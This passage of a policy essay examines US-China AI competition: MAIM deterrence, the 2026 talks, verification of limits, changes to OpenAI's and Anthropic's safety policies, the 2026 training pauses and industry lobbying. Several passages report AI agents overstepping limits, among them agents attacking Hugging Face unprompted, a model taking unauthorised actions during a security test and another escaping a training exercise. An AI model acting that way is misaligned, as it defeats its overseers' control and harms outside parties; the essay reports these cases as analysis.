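In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI because they thought China would respond to it. They expected the project's data centres to be easy to see and hard to protect, and expected China to regard them as an attempt either to dominate China or to build something nobody could control. They also warned, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that fear of losing a close race could push officials "to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control".

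Hendrycks and his co-authors still wanted the United States to compete, for example by making more chips at home. But they proposed to prevent a dash for superintelligence through "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. They named it after mutual assured destruction, in which neither side starts a nuclear war because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, each state threatens to wreck a rival's project before it succeeds. A state whose spies found a dangerous project could start with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks on power and cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought the great powers were already more or less in this position, and suggested making it more stable by agreeing on the steps in advance, building data centres away from cities and allowing inspections.

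The threat of sabotage could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. In the first table, racing alone scores 4 and mutual restraint scores 3. If a wrecked project scores 1 and sabotage works half the time, racing alone is worth 2.5 on average, so a country that expects its rival to hold back would rather hold back too. With these scores, the same is true whenever sabotage works more than a third of the time.

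Several critics doubted that the threat would be clear enough to deter anyone. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, argued in "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work" that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI companies improve their models every few months, and nobody can tell when ordinary business becomes a bid for dominance. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, thought the plan needed changes, including clearer limits, before it could work as deterrence.

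Sabotage may also fail. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence and whether attacks would stop AI projects. A developer can keep copies of its models in several places, and an attack that destroys one data centre may delay it by only a few months. The obvious precedent is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer worm discovered in 2010. It broke about a thousand Iranian centrifuges without starting a war, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

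The most serious objection to MAIM is the risk of escalation. Mutual assured destruction is stable because neither side gains by attacking first, but under MAIM a state gains by attacking early, before its rival has hardened its data centres. If covert sabotage fails, the attacker has to give up or attack a nuclear power more violently. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would go to war over AI, citing Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, also at RAND, who studied the risk of preventive attack. If they are right, war is less likely, but the threat to bomb a data centre is also less believable.

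Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, answered critics in an essay arguing that deterrence was the best option available. A defender of MAIM can reply that a vague limit may still make governments cautious, that the early steps are mild, and that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a strategy for it. The last point is persuasive as a prediction, but stable deterrence is hard to build on it while neither side can see what the other is training on its chips.

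Accidents add to the risk of war. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any government telling them to. If American agents did the same to a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might well think Washington had begun sabotaging China's AI projects.

### The talks of 2026

The new channel between the two governments could help with that kind of confusion. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, in talks that Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls "candid, in-depth and constructive". *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress, had urged them to look for ways to slow the most advanced development. Trump and Xi settled for an AI safety channel when they met at the White House later that month, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set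 up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, and Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the two sides would alert each other directly to serious incidents and expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. These steps are useful, and the two countries could take both without slowing AI development.

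Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, over Beijing's objections. Trump and Xi still met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

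The understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reported that on the same trip, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did put another commitment in writing, a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included that in its written account of the meeting.

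Bessent's wording is also vague. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing its target, while "major military actions" might cover only the start of a campaign. A human could be "involved" by studying the evidence for an hour or by pressing a button to approve the computer's recommendation. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

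Xi's own remarks, as Global Times reported them, were more general. He called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article (Frudd, 2026), reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and then said "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for AI. In a trust dilemma, the remark about guardrails raises the other side's confidence, while the one about winning lowers it.

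Bessent argued that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. He is right that two rivals can keep humans in charge of weapons while competing for customers. Restraint and competition are harder to separate in war, because an army whose computers decide in seconds has an advantage over one that waits for an officer to decide. In late September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

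Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### What a real limit would need

A limit on developing superintelligence would be easier to check than a rule requiring human approval for missile strikes. Developing superintelligence takes things that inspectors can count, while no satellite can show whether a human approved a strike.

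The two countries would first have to define what they were limiting, for example the total computing power used to train one model. They would need an inventory of advanced chips, which they could compare with the sales records of the few companies that make the chips. They would also need inspectors, or tamper-resistant records kept by the chips, to show what the declared chips were doing. Finding undeclared data centres would take satellite images, electricity records and protection for whistleblowers. Katzke and Futerman recommend combining several methods, so that a country would have to evade all of them to cheat.

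Governments dislike this kind of inspection because it reveals too much. Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring has to show that a state is complying without exposing secrets that would help an enemy attack it. The problem is worst for widely used technologies whose civilian and military versions look alike. AI in general is like that, so Katzke and Futerman don't expect a treaty to cover all of it. But they think a superintelligence project would stand out because of the size of its data centres, and that states could expose fewer secrets by keeping training chips away from the computers that run military AI.

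In 2024 it was reasonable to hope that a data centre's size would show whether it was being used to train frontier AI. By 2026 American companies were building very large data centres for ordinary customers, and the chips that run a model for a bank can also train a new one. Size alone therefore reveals little, and inspectors would need to go inside, which could expose commercial and military secrets.

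Inspectors would also have to be quick. If a secret training run takes six months, noticing it after two gives the other country time to respond, but by seven months that country has already lost. Early warning helps even when it can't prevent cheating. For example, if it raises the score for lone restraint in the trust dilemma from 0 to 0.5, a country needs only 33% confidence that its rival will hold back, instead of 50%.

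Better algorithms would gradually weaken any limit on computing power. If developers halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, a fixed cap would allow the equivalent of eight times as much after three years. The two governments would have to keep lowering the cap. Rendall and colleagues expect that widely available hardware will eventually be enough to build superintelligence, in which case counting chips would only delay the problem.

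They see more hope in sharing safety research, since neither country gains if the other loses control of its AI. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing needs no inspectors, but it would do little to restrain a government that thought the risk was already small.

Katzke and Futerman regard political will as a bigger obstacle than technology. An agreement with real checks would put Chinese or international inspectors in American data centres and American inspectors in Chinese ones. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

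## What competitive pressure has done to company safety practice

No treaty limits AI development and the White House accord is voluntary, so AI companies mostly decide for themselves how careful to be. The formal models predict that companies in a close race will cut precautions. This is hard to check because companies make most of the relevant decisions in private. Public safety policies show only what a company allows itself to do. Release decisions show more about what it does, but outsiders hear about few of them. Employees know the most, but the ones who speak publicly may not be typical.

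### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. OpenAI defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A "Critical" model could create a new kind of threat, and needs safeguards even during development.

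The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to respond to competitors' releases. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". Under the full text, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has done this. It must also announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI included the last condition "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

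The clause makes some sense, but only for misuse. OpenAI's safeguards protect people less if a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's unguarded model. If the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, however, a second careless developer adds another chance of escape.

The conditions would prevent the worst spiral, in which two companies with this clause keep undercutting each other's safeguards, because each would have to stay more careful than the other. But a third company without such a rule could lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own level, and the least careful frontier developer would then set the standard for everyone.

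Fortune (2025) reported that Tegmark and others criticized the clause, and that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium risk". The old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it sounds. OpenAI would have to announce any use of the clause, and it doesn't seem to have announced one.

OpenAI might struggle to use the clause honestly anyway. It said in a blog post of 30 November 2026 that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A company in that position can't rigorously confirm much about its rivals' safeguards.

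### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, began in September 2023 with a firmer promise. The company would need stricter safeguards as its models reached certain levels of ability. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if those safeguards aren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet.

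The first of three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave was that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and by the time the studies finished, more powerful models were available.

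The second reason was "an anti-regulatory political climate". Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in as the dangers became clearer, but found that policy had moved toward "prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth". The last reason was that no company could put some of the later safeguards in place alone. Anthropic's example was security against the best foreign intelligence services, which RAND says will probably require government help.

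None of these reasons is simply that Anthropic feared losing customers. But Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, an anonymous critical article, reports that the new policy also contains a more directly competitive argument, that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe". The same argument is made for racing against China. It is sound if the company is more careful than the ones that would overtake it, but most companies probably believe this about themselves.

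Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The condition is sensible for one company, because a leading company is in the best position to wait. But if every company set it, none would pause in a close race, which is when the race models predict the most danger.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise by separating what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Outsiders should therefore learn more about the company, although its commitments are weaker than before.

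In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. The Wall Street Journal blamed competitive pressures, an explanation he finds oversimplified but not wrong. But Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if its rivals didn't make similar ones. Still, some outsiders say that employees repeatedly told them to treat the policy as binding.

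Competition has also spread good rules. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and California, New York and the European Union have since started to require similar ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". Amodei asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also says a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". Both can be true, because caution may help a company recruit researchers even though competition for customers rewards speed.

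### Testing time and late reports

On 11 April 2025, four days before OpenAI published its new framework, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. A person who had tested GPT-4 said testers got six months before its release in 2023. For o3, a much more capable model that OpenAI was about to release, some testers got less than a week. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

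In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful for its staff but that it hadn't cut corners.

Part of the drop in testing time from six months to a week has an innocent explanation. OpenAI says it can now improve models without always repeating a major training run, so it releases them more often and needs quicker tests. A week may be enough for a small update to a model that testers already know well, but it is less likely to be enough for a model with new abilities. The GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities had turned up only two months into testing, and automated tests mostly check for problems people have already thought of.

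Starting the comparison with GPT-4 may also exaggerate the effect of competition on testing time. Most of GPT-4's testing took place in 2022, when OpenAI had few close rivals but also much less practice at testing. Either could explain why the test took so long, and two data points, both from anonymous sources at one company, aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

In 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a model without an accompanying safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later. It said the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a report and said the model wasn't at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report about six weeks later.

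These companies may have done all the tests and been slow to write them up, but a late report still means that customers use a model for weeks before outside researchers can look for gaps in the testing. The cases suggest that companies tend to launch on schedule even when the safety report isn't ready.

### What employees say

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving to avoid contributing to a race between his company and OpenAI. In a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He said both were "gambling with our lives".

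Evan Hubinger's response is more telling, because people who resign in protest are usually the most worried, and he was staying at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science. He agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

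OpenAI employees have made similar complaints. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a technical staff member who wants companies to coordinate "to slow down the race". His colleague Alex Zhao was more worried that governments might tolerate catastrophic risks for fear of falling behind.

These accounts are good evidence that people inside the companies feel they are in a race and think it is moving faster than safety research. They are weaker evidence that any company skipped a particular precaution, since none of them includes an example of a test that didn't happen or a warning that managers ignored.

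### The pauses of 2026

If competition always forced companies to go as fast as they could, none of them would have stopped in 2026. Several did.

| Company and month | What it held back | What came before | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training to prepare models for release, and its largest planned training run of that type | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its Astra model was dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
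| Anthropic, August | Training of some unreleased models | Two incidents reported in late July | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | More incidents with its agents | Until it had added safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests | Still held back on 18 November |
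| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | No incident, according to the company | At least six weeks |

After the Hugging Face attack in July, Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. By August the company was describing a broader change. It had paused reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well, and put a significant number of Astra-related projects on hold until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI told reporters that the change was not simply a reaction to the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That may be true of Astra, because OpenAI would have had to respond to the model's hacking abilities anyway.

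Anthropic's first pause followed a similar pattern. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that one of the two incidents before it involved Claude Mythos 5, which took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in September an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot service from inside a training exercise, one of several incidents that TechCrunch linked to the company's next pause. OpenAI says this pause came at a "real competitive cost". That is probably true, since a company that stops training while its rivals continue will fall behind, but outsiders have no figure to check.

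OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging. The company gave up a planned launch because internal tests found a problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists Astra among the models the company holds back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". Few outsiders would have known about the problem if OpenAI had released the model anyway.

OpenAI also added monitoring that takes about 20% more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). This may be better evidence of the company's priorities than a two-week pause, because OpenAI has to pay for the extra computing power for as long as it keeps the monitoring.

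Meta is harder to judge. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he mentioned this while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down.

### Restraint, or reaction?

Most of these decisions followed either an attack on somebody else's computers or a failed test. They show that companies can stop once something has visibly gone wrong, but the race-to-the-bottom theory is mainly about precautions that companies skip before anything goes wrong. A public incident also changes the incentives, because a company that carries on risks lawsuits, new laws and the loss of worried customers.

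The best evidence of restraint that wasn't prompted by an incident is Anthropic's decision in November to delay the start of training for its next generation of models from that month to January. The company had raised its own standards for this training and didn't yet meet them. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, including some senior technical leaders, and said it had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

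*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week pause would use up almost half of its lead.

There are reasons for some scepticism. Amodei had spent the autumn asking his industry to slow down, so continuing at full speed would have embarrassed him. OpenAI had recently paused too, so Anthropic risked losing less ground by waiting. Some of the extra security also protects Anthropic's trade secrets, which a company might want even if it didn't care about safety. Anthropic is also the only source for the claim that no incident was involved. Its pause is still the clearest case of a leading company choosing to lose time to a competitor before anything forced it to.

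In February, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, and it then delayed training twice in the same year. Its written rules became weaker while its behaviour, as far as outsiders can tell, became more cautious. This complicates the claim that the February change proves a race to the bottom, but it also complicates the case made by Anthropic's supporters, because no rule obliges the company to delay training again.

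OpenAI was both cautious and hurried in its handling of Astra. In its April 2025 framework, the company said it expected to update its rules before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting them in August 2026. When it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, its announcement, *Path to Astra*, still linked to the 2025 framework. The announcement set out stronger safeguards for Astra, but OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, which left outsiders almost no time to judge whether those safeguards were good enough.

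Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms can pause, fits these events better than *Racing to the precipice* does. After July 2026, the leading companies evidently thought the danger was higher than before. It is much less certain what will happen when the memory of the incidents fades, or when one company decides that its new safeguards have solved the problem.

### Which competition causes the pressure

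Most of the direct evidence suggests that the pressure comes from other American companies. Coxon complained about a race between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-4o after a week of safety tests, one day before Google's annual developer conference. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, the Wall Street Journal reported.

The size of the leads also suggests that, for now, American rivals usually limit how long a company can delay a release more than Chinese ones do. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead that size, but nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival.

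Pressure from investors and customers is harder to separate from pressure from rivals, because a company worries about its rivals mostly for financial reasons. Anthropic's old pitch to investors implied that being slightly late could mean losing everything. A company that has raised money on that basis will find it difficult to explain a delay. But Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, so investors evidently tolerate some such sacrifices.

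Chinese companies can put commercial pressure on American ones, just as Google does. In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He was responding to a good product, and might have done the same if a French company had released it.

The Chinese government matters more as a reason not to stop AI development altogether. Amodei argues that a pause is undesirable partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In an earlier essay, which Amadori and colleagues quote, he wrote that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". He can believe this and still wait six weeks, so fear of China seems to limit how long American companies would wait at most, while their American rivals affect whether they will wait another two weeks to finish a test.

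Competition with China may affect company safety most by discouraging American regulation. OpenAI's leaders want common standards so that careful developers aren't at a disadvantage, and the American government might already have imposed some if it were less worried about helping China. Anthropic was describing this indirect pressure when it blamed a political climate that favours competitiveness. Concern about China can therefore lead a company to cut a precaution even when the rival it is responding to is American, because no rule binds them both.

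To test this account, researchers would need companies to publish how many days testers had with each major model, what they found, and whether anyone asked for more time. They could then compare those records with the dates of rivals' launches. If testing periods get shorter when Google is about to release a model but not when DeepSeek is, competition from American companies matters more than competition from Chinese ones.

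They would still have to distinguish the effect of Chinese products from that of the Chinese state. One way would be to check whether companies shorten testing after news of Chinese government plans that involve no new product. Another would be to compare testing times as the American lead over China has changed since 2023. If companies hurry because they fear China, they should have tested for longer when the lead was wide. If they hurried just as much then, tighter chip controls might be good policy for other reasons but wouldn't improve safety much.

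Internal messages would be even more useful, because managers usually give a reason when they refuse to delay a launch. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. If companies let these evaluators report how often someone asked for more testing, and which competitor was mentioned when the request was refused, the public, which has been guessing since 2023, could learn within a year how competitive pressure affects safety testing.

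## How the race argument has shaped lobbying and government policy

Companies that dislike regulation have an obvious reason to encourage the fear that regulation would help China. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2017) warned early about this kind of talk in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They treated the story of a race and an actual race as separate dangers, and thought either could lead developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They presented the paper in early 2018, when few politicians had heard of AGI.

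It is hard to tell whether the race argument has changed any decisions. A senator who already opposes a bill can easily add that it would help Beijing, so counting mentions of China proves little. A decision that changed at the last minute, with China as the stated reason, would be better evidence. A policy that hurt powerful American companies would also be better evidence, because their lobbying couldn't explain it. The best evidence would be an experiment in which officials who heard the race argument chose differently from officials who didn't.

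### What companies have asked for

"When the Chips Are Down", a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, gives the fullest account of the lobbying. One of the four summarised it in the Transformer article on how Silicon Valley sold Washington the race. The paper traces the history of the argument through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, and compares it with what the companies wanted. It finds that companies used China to argue for export controls, military contracts or lighter regulation, depending on what they sold.

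Technology companies were using the race argument against regulation before ChatGPT. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, he warned that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes companies making similar arguments against privacy and antitrust bills.

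This kind of history can show that companies made the argument and stood to gain from it, but not that lawmakers believed it. The authors also searched specifically for uses of the China argument, so they can't say how often companies won without it. Transformer discloses a potential conflict of interest, since its main funder also funded some of the think tanks that, by its account, shaped the chip controls.

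Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, the company's Alexandr Wang ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." It linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Wang had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and that whichever country got new technology into its armed forces fastest would win.

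Wang may well have believed all of this. Two months later he co-authored "Superintelligence Strategy", which opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, so he didn't support every policy that the word "war" might suggest. But a contractor who sells AI to the Pentagon profits if it buys more, and the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

In its March 2025 submission on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. The company wanted faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and fewer copyright restrictions on training data. It justified these requests by arguing that AI built on democratic principles should prevail over authoritarian AI, and it warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

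The link to China is stronger for some of these requests than for others. On copyright, OpenAI argued that Chinese developers would train on American books and articles regardless of American law, which is probably true. But OpenAI could still train on the books if a law made it pay for them, so the request is partly about who bears the cost. The link is weaker for government use of AI. OpenAI would gain a customer if a federal agency bought its chatbot to summarise paperwork, but it is hard to see how the sale would set China back.

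OpenAI's position on regulation has changed while its warnings about China have stayed much the same, so fear of China doesn't seem to have determined which policy the company preferred. In 2023 Altman told the Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, companies spent that year insisting they were "pro-regulation". In May 2025, at a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race", Altman said that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. By late 2026 OpenAI's leaders wanted common standards again.

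### California's SB 1047

The campaign against California's SB 1047 is a better test because it ended in a decision. The bill, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, test for catastrophic risks, keep the ability to shut a model down, and protect it from theft.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to tell their assembly members that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm invests in start-ups that build on openly released models. More specifically, it worried that developers would stop releasing models openly if they could be liable for what other people did with them, and that much of the world might then build on Chinese models instead.

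That worry was reasonable, and by 2026 American businesses were widely using Chinese open models. But the bill did not cause this, because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it in September 2024. The campaigners also said little about the theft provision, although stealing an American model would be one of the quickest ways for China to catch up.

In his veto message, Newsom instead objected that the bill singled out the largest models and ignored smaller ones in risky uses, which could give the public a false sense of security. The China argument may have influenced him privately, or influenced the members of Congress who had asked him for a veto. But concern about China evidently didn't require opposing the bill. Anthropic, whose chief executive was about to publish his case for denying China advanced chips, had concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

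Political spending has since grown. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda". The fund says it opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

### The chip controls

The October 2022 export controls on chips to China are the best evidence that the race argument can cause policy. Nvidia and other American chipmakers lost sales because of the controls, so they are hard to explain as a favour to industry. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States used to try to stay a couple of generations ahead in chips but now had to keep as large a lead as possible. The government could have written narrower rules if it had only wanted to keep particular weapons from China.

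Officials' stated reasons for the controls were mostly military, including China's modernisation of its armed forces. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* gives more weight to the fear that China might reach AGI first. Transformer, drawing on a WIRED report, traces the controls to a few officials who had worked together at the White House science office or at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). One of them, Jason Matheny, had also researched existential risk at Oxford. That makes the AGI explanation plausible for some of the people involved, but it doesn't show that the president or the Commerce Department shared the fear. The controls also came out a month before ChatGPT, which made AGI a common topic in Washington.

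Under Trump, officials have used the same goal to defend opposite decisions.

| Date | Decision | How it was meant to help |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden restricts sales of advanced chips | Keeps as large a lead as possible |
| April 2025 | Trump requires licences to sell Nvidia's H20 to China | Keeps the chips out of Chinese supercomputers |
| July 2025 | Trump lets H20 sales resume | Keeps Chinese developers dependent on American chips |
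| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the stronger H200 | Supports American jobs while protecting the lead |

The April rule led Nvidia to take a multibillion-dollar charge on chips it could no longer sell, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the rule's reversal to personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that America was better off if China depended on American chips. The government then arranged to take 15% of the revenue, and later set its share of H200 sales at 25%. If the chips were a serious danger, taking a share of the revenue would do little to reduce it.

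Advocates of tight controls have a strong reply to Huang. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a former Trump official, cites estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, against about 6.9 million for the United States. That is roughly 1% to 2% of the US total. With so few chips, China will buy what it can from Nvidia and keep building its own industry anyway. Congress has mostly sided with Feith. A House committee advanced several export-control bills in April 2026, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, an expert comment that doubts the controls will work.

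Wanting to win the race doesn't determine a president's policy on chips. Trump had advisers who cared more about market share than Biden's did, and he also spoke with a very persuasive chief executive.

### The AI Action Plan and a cancelled ceremony

The full title of Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins "Winning the Race". The plan called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of data centres, more government purchasing of AI, especially by the Pentagon, and pressure on states not to regulate. It included much of what OpenAI had asked for but did not address copyright.

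Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks said afterwards that R1 showed Trump had been right to do it, but R1 could justify the decision only in hindsight. The Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

The plan also included research on interpreting and controlling AI systems, government testing of frontier models for national security risks, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. People who worry about AI safety had wanted these measures for years. If the title "Winning the Race" helped persuade a sceptical White House to accept them, the race framing also did some good.

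The race argument can also lead to more government intervention. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes Washington asserting influence over the whole AI industry in the name of beating China, which brings American policy closer to the Chinese model. For example, the US government collects a share of Nvidia's Chinese sales.

Members of Congress invoke the race to support policies they were already working on. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) describes Andy Barr, a Republican from coal-mining Kentucky, warning that the country was close to losing because China was building new coal-fired power plants. Another Republican raised China at a hearing on broadband permits. One expert quoted in ArcaMax's copy of the article accepted that "the competition itself is real" but said people use it to unlock policies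 that should be judged on their own merits.

The clearest case of the race argument changing a decision is Trump's 2026 order on early access to models, in which the period was cut from 90 days to 30. According to a June 2026 Carnegie Endowment analysis, he was due to sign the 90-day version but cancelled the ceremony a few hours before it started. He told reporters "We're leading China" and said he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead. He signed the 30-day version two weeks later.

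Trump was hours from signing a finished order, so the change needs some explanation, and the one he gave, China, fits what he then did. He may have had other reasons, and China is easier to defend in public than complaints from companies. The change gave government experts 60 fewer days to look for dangerous abilities in each new model. Since the order was voluntary, it is hard to see how the longer period would have endangered the American lead.

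### The fight over state laws

Congress has passed little AI regulation, so most of it comes from the states. In 2024, 41 states enacted 107 pieces of AI legislation with support from both parties, according to *A dangerous plan to win the AI race is circulating*, from New York University's CSMaP.

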